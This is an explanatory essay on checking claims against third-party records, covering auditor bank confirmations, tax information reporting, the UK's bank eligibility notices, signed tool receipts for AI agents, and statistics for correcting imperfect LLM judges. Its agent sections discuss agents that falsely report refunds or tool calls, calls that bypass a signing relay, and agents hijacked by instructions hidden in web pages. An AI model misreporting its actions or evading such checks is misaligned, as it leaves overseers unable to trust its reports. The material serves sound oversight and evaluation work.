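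US rules are stricter about cash. Under AS 2310, which applies to audits of US-listed companies for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors must confirm cash held by others or look directly at the outside party's own information. They can't rely solely on letters that ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong, since silence might mean nobody opened the letter. Auditors who send requests through an electronic service must also consider whether the client could interfere with it.

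An answer from someone other than the record holder can be unreliable, as the case of the German payments company Wirecard shows. Wirecard claimed to hold large sums in Asian bank accounts managed by a trustee. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about an account said to contain up to €1 billion. EY had instead accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. Singapore prosecutors later charged the trustee's director with falsifying letters about the balances.

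By the time of the 2019 audit, the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. EY received documents confirming the balances, but the banks told it in June 2020 that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard then admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

An auditor who asks a bank to confirm a client's balance can still be deceived if the client handles the mail. The auditors of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in 2003, wrote to Bank of America but reportedly sent the letter through Parmalat's own mail. The reply, on the bank's letterhead, confirmed €3.95 billion that did not exist.

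These cases support the rule that a reply should come from the record holder by a route the audited party doesn't control, but the rule isn't quite sufficient. One of the Philippine banks suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on a false Wirecard document, and the other suspected one of its staff of fabricating a certificate. An auditor who telephoned the right branch might have reached one of these employees. The reply also has to come from someone the bank has authorised to give it, preferably in a department with no connection to the customer.

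An AI agent can also control the route between the evaluator and the record holder. If the agent forwards an email from the payment provider confirming a refund, the evaluator is in the same position as EY with the trustee's letters. If the evaluator writes to the provider but gets the address from the agent, the case is closer to Parmalat. The evaluator should take the address from the company's contract with the provider and have the reply sent to an inbox the agent can't open.

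### Employers and banks that report income

An auditor asks about one company at a time. Tax authorities get similar evidence about millions of people by requiring employers and banks to report what they pay. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) compares these reports with people's tax returns, and its estimates for 2014–2016 show much less misreporting of the kinds of income that more of these reports cover.

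| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Wages, which employers report and withhold tax from | 1% |
| Income with substantial reporting but no withholding, such as interest | 6% |
| Income with some reporting, such as capital gains | 15% |
| Income with little or no reporting, such as a sole trader's profits | 55% |

The IRS has since published projections for later years, including 2022, but these mostly apply the 2014–2016 compliance rates to newer economic data, so they aren't new evidence on whether reporting works.

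The table doesn't prove that reporting causes people to be honest. Wages differ from business profits in other ways, too. For example, employers withhold much of the tax on wages before anyone fills in a return. People who want to hide income may choose cash work. Sole traders also have to calculate their expenses, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. The 55% is partly a statistical estimate of income that IRS auditors failed to find, since unreported cash is hard to detect even in an audit.

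An experiment in Denmark gives better evidence, although it didn't vary reporting either. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 people. The audits found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and around 40% of the income that only they could report. The following year, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

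The researchers randomised the audits and letters but not the kind of income, which limits what the gap between 0.3% and 40% can show. But both figures come from one country's taxpayers under one set of audits, and the gap is hard to explain by unusual honesty among Danes, because many of them weren't honest about income that nobody else reported. The lack of response to the letters also fits the idea that third-party reports had left little to correct.

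Third-party reporting can also shift misreporting to items that no third party reports. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told the firms they had declared less revenue than other parties' records indicated. The firms raised their declared revenue, often to match the authority's figure. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of declared revenue, so they paid only slightly more tax.

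An agent trained against a payment provider's monthly list of refunds might behave similarly. It would gain little from inventing refunds, but the list wouldn't show whether the agent had told customers the truth about delivery dates. Third-party reports also fail when both parties want to hide the payment. If a builder and an employer agree on cash wages, the tax authority has nothing to match, though hiding the payments gets harder as a firm hires more people who could expose them.

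### A question sent to every bank account that receives a benefit

A recent British scheme combines a question with regular reporting. People generally can't get Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, if they have more than £16,000 in savings, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can't see claimants' bank accounts. A law passed in 2025 lets DWP send banks an Eligibility Verification Notice, which requires them to search their own records for claimants who may be breaking the rules.

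Under DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), a notice gives a bank a test to apply, such as whether an account that receives Universal Credit, together with the holder's other accounts at the bank, contains more than £16,000. Another test could be whether there are signs that someone has spent longer abroad than the benefit allows. The notice doesn't name anyone, because the law forbids DWP from giving banks personal data for this purpose. Notices can cover Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance.

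For each match, the bank returns the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account met the test. It may also have to give the date when the account most recently began to meet the test. The bank isn't allowed to send a list of transactions and can face a penalty if it does. It returns nothing about accounts that don't match.

A match establishes a fact about the bank's records, that certain accounts met the test, but not that DWP has overpaid anyone. Suppose a claimant has £20,000, of which £15,000 is compensation that DWP must ignore under the benefit rules. Only £5,000 counts, which is below the £6,000 at which savings start to reduce Universal Credit, so the payment could be correct. The account might also belong to someone else, such as a relative who manages the claim or a landlord who receives the rent directly.

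The absence of a match doesn't prove that a claimant is under the limit either. Someone with £10,000 at each of two banks is over the limit, but neither bank would report them, since each searches only its own records. Accounts held abroad are outside the scheme. A claimant's savings may also be in a partner's separate account, which counts towards a joint claim but isn't linked to the account that receives the benefit.

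DWP is not allowed to decide on a person's benefit automatically from a match. Before suspending a payment or changing an award, its staff must consider the other information it holds, such as savings the claimant has already declared. Robodebt, by contrast, turned a mismatch into a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Before sending each notice, DWP must record why it is necessary and proportionate, and a senior civil servant must approve it. An independent reviewer will publish a report each year on whether DWP and the banks follow the rules and whether the notices help to find incorrect payments. The reviewer can ask DWP for any relevant information but won't have free access to its systems, so it will have to trust DWP to hand over the right records.

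Civil liberties groups such as Big Brother Watch have objected that the scheme makes banks search the accounts of everyone on these benefits, nearly all of whom are under no suspicion. The code confirms that banks may send DWP information about people who don't claim anything. If a benefit goes into a joint account, for example, the bank may return details of every account that either holder has there. DWP says it will destroy irrelevant information without using it. But it won't tell account holders each time a bank shares their data, so someone whose details it received by mistake may never find out.

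In written answers on 2 November 2026, the government confirmed that DWP had issued the first notice (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It wouldn't name the bank that received it or the benefit it covered, saying fraudsters could use the information. A day later, it told Parliament that it expected to issue more during this trial period but had no target.

The government projects savings of £1.2 billion over five years. That is £240 million a year on average, or about 2.5% of the £9.5 billion it overpaid in benefits in 2024–25. It told the UK Parliament that it couldn't split the projected savings between fraud, claimants' mistakes and its own mistakes. It hasn't published how many matches turn out to be overpayments, the figure needed to judge how well the question works.

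Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, reports that in November 2026 the chancellor dropped a related plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. Jeffery (2026), in *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending*, links that plan to the same £16,000 limit. The plan seems to have been separate from the notices, since they apply to accounts that already receive a benefit. On the day Lynch's article appeared, the government told the UK Parliament that the trial of the notices was continuing.

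### Record holders with a stake in the answer

DWP can compel a bank to reply, and the bank has little reason to care whether a particular customer qualifies for Universal Credit. Most evaluators cannot compel a reply, and some record holders would lose money by answering honestly.

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied court cases involving this kind of dispute. A person who challenges an automated decision often needs the developer's records to show that the system is faulty, but the developer can argue that the person hasn't yet shown enough to justify access. The researchers looked at 24 cases in which someone asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

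In one of those cases, a California court reasoned that expert testimony and published studies were enough to assess the program. Much of this evidence came from the developer, who had a financial interest in the program. A New Jersey court later granted access, after noting that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies put forward. The court had also heard that a similar program's code contained a flaw its documentation didn't reveal.

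A payment provider that confirms refunds could have a milder conflict of interest. If it has promised customers that 99.9% of refunds will arrive on time, it may prefer not to report the ones that didn't. The evaluator could also ask the customer's bank, which has its own record of the money arriving and no reason to protect the provider.

Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a court can sometimes get the evidence it needs without making a company reveal everything. For example, a signed answer to one question could show whether a refund arrived without revealing anything else in the bank's ledger.

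### Receipts for AI agents

Letters and notices are too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour. Several developers have proposed that software issue a signed receipt for each call, stating that the call took place and what its result was. The table shows what different kinds of evidence could establish about a $686 refund.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
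| Receipt from the agent's own runtime | A call and the reply to it | Whoever runs the agent |
| Receipt from a separate relay program | A call and the reply to it, if they went through the relay | Whoever runs the relay |
| Receipt from the payment service | That the service received the call and reported a result | The service |
| Notarised web session | That a website sent a particular reply | The website's owner, or the user and the notary together |
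| Zero-knowledge proof about a signed record | That the record meets a condition | Whoever signed the record |

None of these directly proves that money reached the customer. The last three come close if the service, website or signer is the customer's bank, because the bank's entry is the deciding record.

The runtime is the ordinary software that runs a language model and carries out the tool calls it requests. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime writes a receipt for each call, listing the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some of the facts returned. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key kept from the model. A checking program then compares the model's report with the receipts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim.

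Basu tested this on 1,800 invented cases, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of claims about calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it raised false alarms on 4% of the clean cases. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six error types average about 87%, even though each type had the same number of cases. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones.

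A valid receipt can contain a false fact. Even claims that the system marked as fully verified were wrong 1.3% of the time, mostly because the tool had returned bad data. If a payment service replies "refund accepted" and the bank later rejects the refund, the runtime's receipt will still show that the agent reported the reply correctly. This failure was common in the storage experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues, where the service accepted some calls that had no effect.

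Receipts from the runtime can protect a company from its model's mistakes. A customer still has to trust the company, because it holds the signing key and could create a receipt for a refund that the agent never requested. Basu's type of signature also uses the same secret key to create and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt could forge one.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing key out of the agent's process. A separate relay program passes calls between the agent and its tools, and signs what goes through. The agent can't reach the key, which helps if someone has taken it over with instructions hidden in a web page. The relay distinguishes calls that succeeded from those that failed, those the tool rejected before doing anything, and those during which the tool crashed. Only a successful call can support a claim that the agent did something.

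In a test on 60 replies by agents using live tools, Maxwell's system flagged 25 of the 26 unsupported claims, but also 13 of the 34 replies that were fine. On a company's real traffic, where most claims are true, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the false claims. The system can't detect calls that bypass the relay, and it doesn't protect against a tool that falsely reports success.

### Receipts signed by the service that the agent calls

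Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the signature should come from the service at the other end of the call, which saw the request and usually has less reason to lie about it. Figuera's design, called Sello, works as follows for a company whose agent issues refunds:

1. The company gives the agent a digital pass to show to the payment service. The pass contains a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to the company. The issuer of the pass signs it, so the agent can't substitute a key of its own.
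2. The agent asks the payment service for a refund and shows the pass. The service checks the signature on the pass and then processes or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt that includes the type of action, the time, the result, and a fingerprint of both the request and the reply. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and changing the text would change the code.
4. The service encrypts the receipt with the company's public key and signs it with its own private key.
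5. The service sends the receipt to a public log. Independent witnesses sign the state of the log, so nobody can later delete or change an entry unnoticed.
6. The company searches the log for receipts linked to the agent's pass, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Anyone who reads the log can see which service issued each receipt, but not the contents. On a laptop, creating a receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28.

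The receipt contains fingerprints instead of the full request, so it doesn't by itself show that the refund was for $686. The company would need a copy of the request, perhaps from the agent's log, and could then check that its fingerprint matches the one in the receipt. A service could also add the amount to the receipt as an extra field.

A thief who steals the service's signing key could create false receipts and date them before the theft. Figuera's rule therefore relies on the time the log received each entry. The company rejects any receipt logged after the service announces that its key is no longer safe. This rule doesn't catch false receipts logged between the theft and the announcement.

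Figuera compares Sello with seven similar projects and rates it as the only one in which the service the agent calls signs the receipt. That seems too harsh on Signet, one of the seven, because Figuera also describes a recent version of Signet that lets a tool's server sign its responses with its own key.

### Missing receipts

Receipts are better at proving that something happened than that nothing else did. A company that finds a receipt for a $686 refund knows that the payment service recorded the refund. To know that the agent didn't issue the refund twice, it needs every receipt. The current version of Sello doesn't guarantee that a log will return them all. The log might return ten receipts when there are 20, and all ten would pass the checks. To guard against this, the company could download the whole log and search it, or ask services to use several logs.

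An agent can also act without calling any service that issues receipts. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular signals even when the agent hasn't called them, so that a missing signal would be noticeable, but hasn't built this. If a service and the company running the agent agree to lie, a single receipt won't expose them. A second receipt from the customer's bank might, because a real refund should also leave a record there.

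Sello's main obstacle is that, as Figuera acknowledges, no service had adopted it in 2026 and services have no reason to do so yet. Services might adopt it if regulators required receipts for high-risk systems, or if payment companies refused to settle transactions without them.

Slow adoption also makes a missing receipt less informative. Take 1,000 refund messages again, 70 of them false, and assume that false ones never have a receipt at any level of adoption. If payment services issue receipts for 30% of real refunds, 721 messages will lack one, and about 10% of those will be false, hardly more than the 7% in the full set. At 99%, only about 79 messages will lack a receipt, and 88% of those will be false.

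### Notarised web sessions

Another approach doesn't need the record holder to adopt anything. When someone opens their bank's website, the browser and the bank agree on secret keys that protect the pages they exchange. The browser can tell that a page came from the bank. But a saved copy of the session can't prove this to anyone else, because the customer's computer has the same keys and could have used them to forge a page.

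Systems such as TLSNotary solve this by splitting the customer's side of the keys with a second party, the notary. The customer logs in as usual, but the customer's computer can't set up the connection or forge the bank's reply without the notary's help. When the encrypted reply arrives, the computer must commit to it, fixing the data so that it can't be changed later, before receiving what it needs to verify the page. The customer can then show the evaluator a single line, such as the balance on 1 June, and hide the rest. The notary doesn't see the page, and the bank doesn't have to change its website.

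A notarised page proves that the bank's website sent a particular reply. The evaluator has to trust the website and, unless the evaluator acts as the notary, that the customer and the notary aren't working together. The page can still mislead by omission, since the customer chooses which account to open. A customer with £3,000 in one account and £20,000 in another could notarise only the first.

For refunds, a company could notarise the page of its payment provider's website that shows the refund as paid. The evaluator would need to check that the web address belongs to the provider and that the agent can't edit the entry showing the refund. If the agent has typed "refund completed" in a notes field on the page, the notarised copy will be genuine, but the note won't prove that the refund was paid.

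### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. For example, a claimant could prove that their balance was below $5,000 on 1 June, and the evaluator would learn nothing else about the amount. A notarised line from the record would reveal the balance itself.

The proof must start from trustworthy data. Otherwise the claimant could make up a balance of $3,200 and correctly prove that it is less than $5,000. The data could come from a statement signed by the bank or from a notarised session. *DECO* (2020), by Fan Zhang, Deepak Maram and colleagues, describes a system that uses notarised sessions. Like the original page, the proof covers only the account the claimant selected.

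If the bank is willing to answer questions, it can simply sign the statement "the balance on 1 June was below $5,000", much as British banks now report which accounts are above a threshold. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when a bank issues standard statements but won't answer a separate question for each evaluator.

Some researchers instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a company ran a particular AI model correctly. Basu points out that a model can run correctly and still produce a false answer. These proofs are also slow. One system takes minutes per query, and another is reportedly thousands of times slower than running the model. They could help a customer check that a company used the model it advertised, but not whether that model's report of a refund was true.

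## How can error rates be measured when few outputs can be checked?

Each answer from a bank or payment provider settles one case, and somebody has to request it, wait for it and sometimes pay for it. A company whose agent sends 10,000 refund messages a month may be able to check only a few hundred. The company can still use those checks to estimate how many messages are false, provided it chooses which messages to check in the right way.

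### What the flagged cases leave out

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims and a detection system flags 500 of them. Investigators check all 500 and find 300 frauds. The agency knows that 60% of the flags were right, but it doesn't know how many frauds the system missed. The system caught every fraud if the other 9,500 claims are all honest, but only about 3% (300 out of 9,800) if they are all fraudulent.

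Looking only at flagged claims can also make a worse system seem better. If the agency raised the threshold so that the system flagged 250 claims, of which 225 were frauds, 90% of the flags would be right. But the system would miss 75 frauds that it used to catch.

The agency therefore has to check some claims that the system didn't flag. Suppose it picks 190 of the 9,500 at random and finds two frauds, a rate of about 1.05%. That implies about 100 frauds among all the unflagged claims and about 400 in total, so the system's recall would be 300 out of 400, or 75%.

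Two frauds are too few to estimate recall precisely. If the true fraud rate among unflagged claims were 3.75%, a random sample of 190 would contain two or fewer frauds 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 0.13%, the sample would contain two or more 2.5% of the time. These two rates are the ends of the 95% confidence interval, which corresponds to between 12 and 356 missed frauds. The system's recall could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 96%. With 1,900 checks and 20 frauds, the recall estimate would still be 75%, but the interval would run from about 66% to 83%.

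In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) distinguish what the checked cases prove from what an evaluator can infer because the cases were selected at random. After the 190 extra checks, 9,310 claims remain unchecked, so the checks prove only that between 302 and 9,612 claims are fraudulent. The much narrower interval depends on the 190 having been picked at random. If staff had picked the claims that were quickest to check, finding the same two frauds would be weak evidence about the rest.

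### Verification bias and selective labels

An analyst who pooled all 690 checked claims would find 302 frauds, of which the system had flagged 300, and would estimate its recall at 99% instead of 75%. The estimate is too high because investigators checked every flagged claim but only one in 50 of the others.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive screening test than after a negative one, so a study limited to patients who had biopsies leaves out most of the cancers the test missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described a correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). Their method uses the patients who had biopsies to estimate how common the disease is after each test result, then applies each rate to everyone with that result. In the benefits example, this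 means applying the 1.05% rate to all 9,500 unflagged claims.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result and the same recorded details, doctors choose whom to check for reasons unrelated to the disease. This assumption fails if a caseworker picks 190 unflagged claims because they seemed odd. Fraud may be more common in those claims than in the other 9,310, and the correction would then overstate the number of fraudulent claims missed.

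Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied a harder version in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases the defendant. Judges also notice things that no file records, such as whether a family has come to offer support. Defendants released despite a worrying file may therefore be safer than jailed defendants with the same file. An algorithm tested only on released defendants could then appear safe to use for jailed defendants, on whom it was never tested.

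Their remedy relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The researchers start with the people whom a lenient judge released and let the algorithm pick more of them to jail, until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They can then compare how often the people released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge fail to return to court. The same comparison could work for caseworkers who get claims at random and differ in how many they investigate, but it can't provide any information about a kind of case that no caseworker investigates.

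### Choosing which outputs to check

The simplest reliable method is to give every output the same chance of selection. A company may prefer to check some kinds of output more often, such as large refunds, because they matter more. It can still get a fair estimate by weighting each checked case by one divided by its chance of selection, a rule that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. In the benefits example, every flagged claim was checked, so each counts once. Each unflagged claim had a 2% chance of being checked, so each one checked counts 50 times. The checks found 300 frauds among the flagged claims and 2 among the unflagged ones, which gives an estimated total of 300 + 2 × 50 = 400.

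The rule works only if every output has some chance of selection and the company knows what that chance is. If one foreign bank never replies to questions, refunds sent there have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence. Very small chances are also a problem, because a single fraudulent claim selected with a 0.1% chance would add 1,000 frauds to the estimate.

In a stratified sample, the evaluator sorts outputs into groups, checks a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice exam questions by the model's stated confidence. That confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the evaluator uses it only to form the groups. Grouping helps if right answers are more common in some groups than in others.

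GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. When the researchers simulated audits of 200 answers, their estimate had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points if they divided the checks in proportion to group size. The typical error was 4.6 points if they gave each group the same number of checks, because most answers fell into a few large groups that then got too few. By the standard formula, a plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping the answers helped slightly with proportional allocation but made the estimate worse with equal allocation.

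Evaluators can also concentrate their checks on outputs where automatic graders disagree. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes an audit of 120 out of 3,759 web-agent runs. The sample favored runs where a language-model judge and a set of checking programs gave different verdicts, and the auditor saw neither verdict. Sampling this way is an efficient way to learn which grader is right, but the raw failure rate in the sample would not be the failure rate across all runs.

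Sometimes a sample contains no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of checking n random outputs and finding nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of checks

If 300 checks find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 refunds could still include 100 false messages. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors. Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to their coffee-ordering agent, whose automatic gate caught none of 23 confirmed defects. That result might have been bad luck, but the gate's true recall for defects like these was probably no higher than 13%.

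### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model can judge all 10,000 messages cheaply, but it misses some false messages and flags some true ones, so the share it flags usually differs from the share that is false. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening tests in 1978, and researchers now use it for AI judges.

The correction needs two facts about the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of false outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of true outputs it accepts. Flags come from both kinds of output:

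flagged share = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the error rate gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + error rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%. The error rate is then 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 33%. In a set of 1,000 outputs, about 333 would be false. The judge would flag 67 of those and 33 of the 667 true ones, or 100 in total. If its sensitivity were 30% and it still flagged 10% of outputs, the error rate would be 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%.

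The next table shows the error rate implied by the same 10% of flags for other judges.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 99% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 33% | 0% |
| 30% | 31% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 15% | 9% | 0% |

In the last column, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. A company that doesn't know whether its judge's specificity is 90% or 99% learns very little from a 10% flag rate. Zhang and colleagues used the case that gives 33% to illustrate how far a gate might undercount defects, not as an estimate for their agent. They assumed the specificity and took the 20% sensitivity from the share of recurring problems the gate caught, which may differ from the share of faulty conversations it would flag.

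The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is the judge's flag rate for false outputs minus its flag rate for true ones. Mohammadi measured the same quantity as paired discrimination. It is zero when the messages are identical or when a gate never flags anything. The flagged share is then the same whatever the error rate, so the error rate cannot be calculated from it.

Even when the correction works, a weak judge makes it imprecise. Dividing by 0.15 turns a mistake of one percentage point in the flagged share into a mistake of almost seven points in the error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for computing confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the judge's own error rates.

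Even with a good judge, the measured error rate can need correcting when errors are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With these values, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

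A judge's sensitivity can change when the agent changes, so a company that measures it once and keeps using the figure can misestimate a new agent's error rate. Suppose 7% of an old agent's messages are false, and a judge catches 60% of those, with a specificity of 95%. A new agent writes more convincingly. The judge catches only 30% of its false messages, with the same specificity, and 10% of its messages are false. The judge flags 8.85% of the old agent's messages and 7.5% of the new one's. With the old sensitivity, the correction gives error rates of 7% for the old agent and 4.5% for the new one, so the new agent appears to send a smaller share of false messages when it actually sends a larger one.

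Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this with real models. On biology questions, one judge's flag rates for wrong and right answers differed by about 38 percentage points when it judged one model and by about 9 when it judged another. In one comparison of the two models' accuracy, using the same correction for both ranked the better model lower with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing a correction between them, but this requires many of the checks that sharing was meant to save.

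Auditing answers directly may take fewer human labels than measuring a judge's error rates. Choi and colleagues compared how many labels each method needed to reach the same precision. Measuring the judge took fewer labels in only six of 56 pairings of judge and model on one exam, and in none on a second exam that included images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but measuring its error rates took four times as many labels as a direct audit. The comparison favoured the judge because it assumed that the evaluator could find the right mix of correct and incorrect answers without extra checks.

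### Combining many judgements with a few audits

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge without needing to know its sensitivity or specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The evaluator takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average correction found in a random audit:

estimated error rate = share the judge flags overall + (share false in the audit − share the judge flags in the audit)

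Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 refund messages, or 10%. Clerks look up a random 300 in the payment database and find that 36, or 12%, are false. The judge had flagged 27 of those 300, or 9%. The estimated share of false messages is 10% + (12% − 9%) = 13%. This is higher than the audit's 12% because the audit happened to include a smaller share of flagged messages than the full set.

Combining the audit with the judge's verdicts can make the estimate more precise. The audit alone would give a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. If 22 of the judge's 27 flags were right, the combined estimate would have a margin of about 2.8 points, because the judge's verdicts account for some of the variation between messages. A poor judge would add noise, so a refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's contribution by how useful it is, and can reduce it to almost nothing.

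Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They used three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, each with 414 to 494 votes. They had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the votes, and gave each method a random 10% of the real votes. They repeated this 1,000 times to measure how often each method's 90% confidence interval contained the true win rate.

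Taking the judge's verdicts at face value gave intervals that missed the true rate every time in three of the six combinations of judge and match-up. The PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless for a rate between 0 and 100%.

The judges seem to have contributed little even to PPI++. The standard formula gives a 90% interval about 25 points wide from the 40 to 50 revealed votes alone. The experiment shows that PPI++ can protect an evaluator from a bad judge, but not that these judges reduced the number of human votes needed.

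*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) reports that with 40 or fewer human labels, adjusting the judge's contribution in this way made the results look more precise than they were. The researchers turned the adjustment off for their human data.

Most of these methods also assume that the evaluator doesn't change the sampling plan in response to earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. But a company might want to check more of whatever has been going wrong, or stop as soon as it has a clear answer. Ordinary confidence intervals become misleading if someone looks at the results after every check and uses them to decide when to stop.

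*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns where human labels are hardest to predict and sends more audits there, while giving every output at least some chance of being audited. It weights the results to account for those chances, and its intervals remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. On Chatbot Arena votes, it needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Being able to stop at any time requires more labels, though. A company that fixed the number of checks in advance would need at most about 385 random ones for an ordinary 95% interval of that width.

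All these methods correct the judge's results towards the auditor's verdicts, which depend on what the auditor reads. That is enough on Chatbot Arena, where the goal is to estimate human votes. If a company's auditors read transcripts instead of the payment database, the corrected figure will estimate how many messages look false to a careful reader, which may differ from how many are false.

### How a benefits agency measures its errors

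The UK's benefits department, DWP, has used random samples for decades to estimate how much it pays in error. For the financial year ending in March 2026, its reviewers examined 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those being paid across the six benefits covered. A small share of a large population can be enough because precision depends mainly on the number of claims checked. The reviewers examined 3,998 Universal Credit claims, or 0.07%, and found that 21 in 100 were overpaid. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points.

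DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) describes the review. Staff first compare what different government systems record about the claim. They then interview the claimant, usually by telephone, and ask for evidence. For benefits that depend on income and savings, this evidence includes bank statements for all the claimant's accounts. If staff suspect fraud, a trained investigator takes over.

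DWP uses the sample for this purpose rather than its ordinary fraud investigations, because those begin with tip-offs and risk indicators and so cover only cases somebody had already noticed. The sample can include frauds nobody had suspected. Its reviewers also apply a lower standard of proof, since they can classify an overpayment as fraud on suspicion of intent, without the evidence a court would require.

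DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, and underpaid 0.4% through its own mistakes. For Universal Credit, the overpayment rate was 8.5%. About 9% of spending went on benefits that nobody reviewed that year, so the error estimates for those benefits rely on older reviews or assumptions.

Reviewers still can't see every error. If someone works for cash and never pays it into a bank, the earnings don't appear on a bank statement. DWP expects this to have little effect on the total, but can't confirm that from its sample. The claimant also supplies the statements, so reviewers might miss an account that the claimant doesn't mention.

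The reviews also don't test whether about two million households qualify for an extra Universal Credit payment for people whose health limits their ability to prepare for work. DWP estimates that checking this would reveal about £610 million of overpayments that claimants couldn't reasonably have known to report. The reviews exclude the advances DWP pays to new claimants before their first payment, where it estimates fraud and error at between £20 million and £90 million.

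Some claimants never answer, and in 1.8% of the sampled cases DWP couldn't carry out an effective review and had no evidence of why. It records such cases as fraud, then checks later whether the person has claimed again. If they have, and their circumstances and payments are much the same as before, it removes the fraud classification. If they haven't, and there was no earlier suspicion of fraud, it leaves the case out of the headline estimate.

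How DWP treats missing evidence can noticeably change its fraud estimate. When people who had failed to send evidence reclaimed Universal Credit, the department used to restart their payments without asking for it again, so it could never clear them of the recorded fraud. It now checks the evidence before restarting payments. That change alone lowered its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for the previous year by £130 million.

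The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes a similar figure for food benefits. USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. This counts underpayments as well as overpayments, so it isn't comparable with the UK's 3.2%. It also doesn't measure fraud, as USDA (2025) acknowledged when it released the previous year's rate.

### Estimating errors from agreement alone

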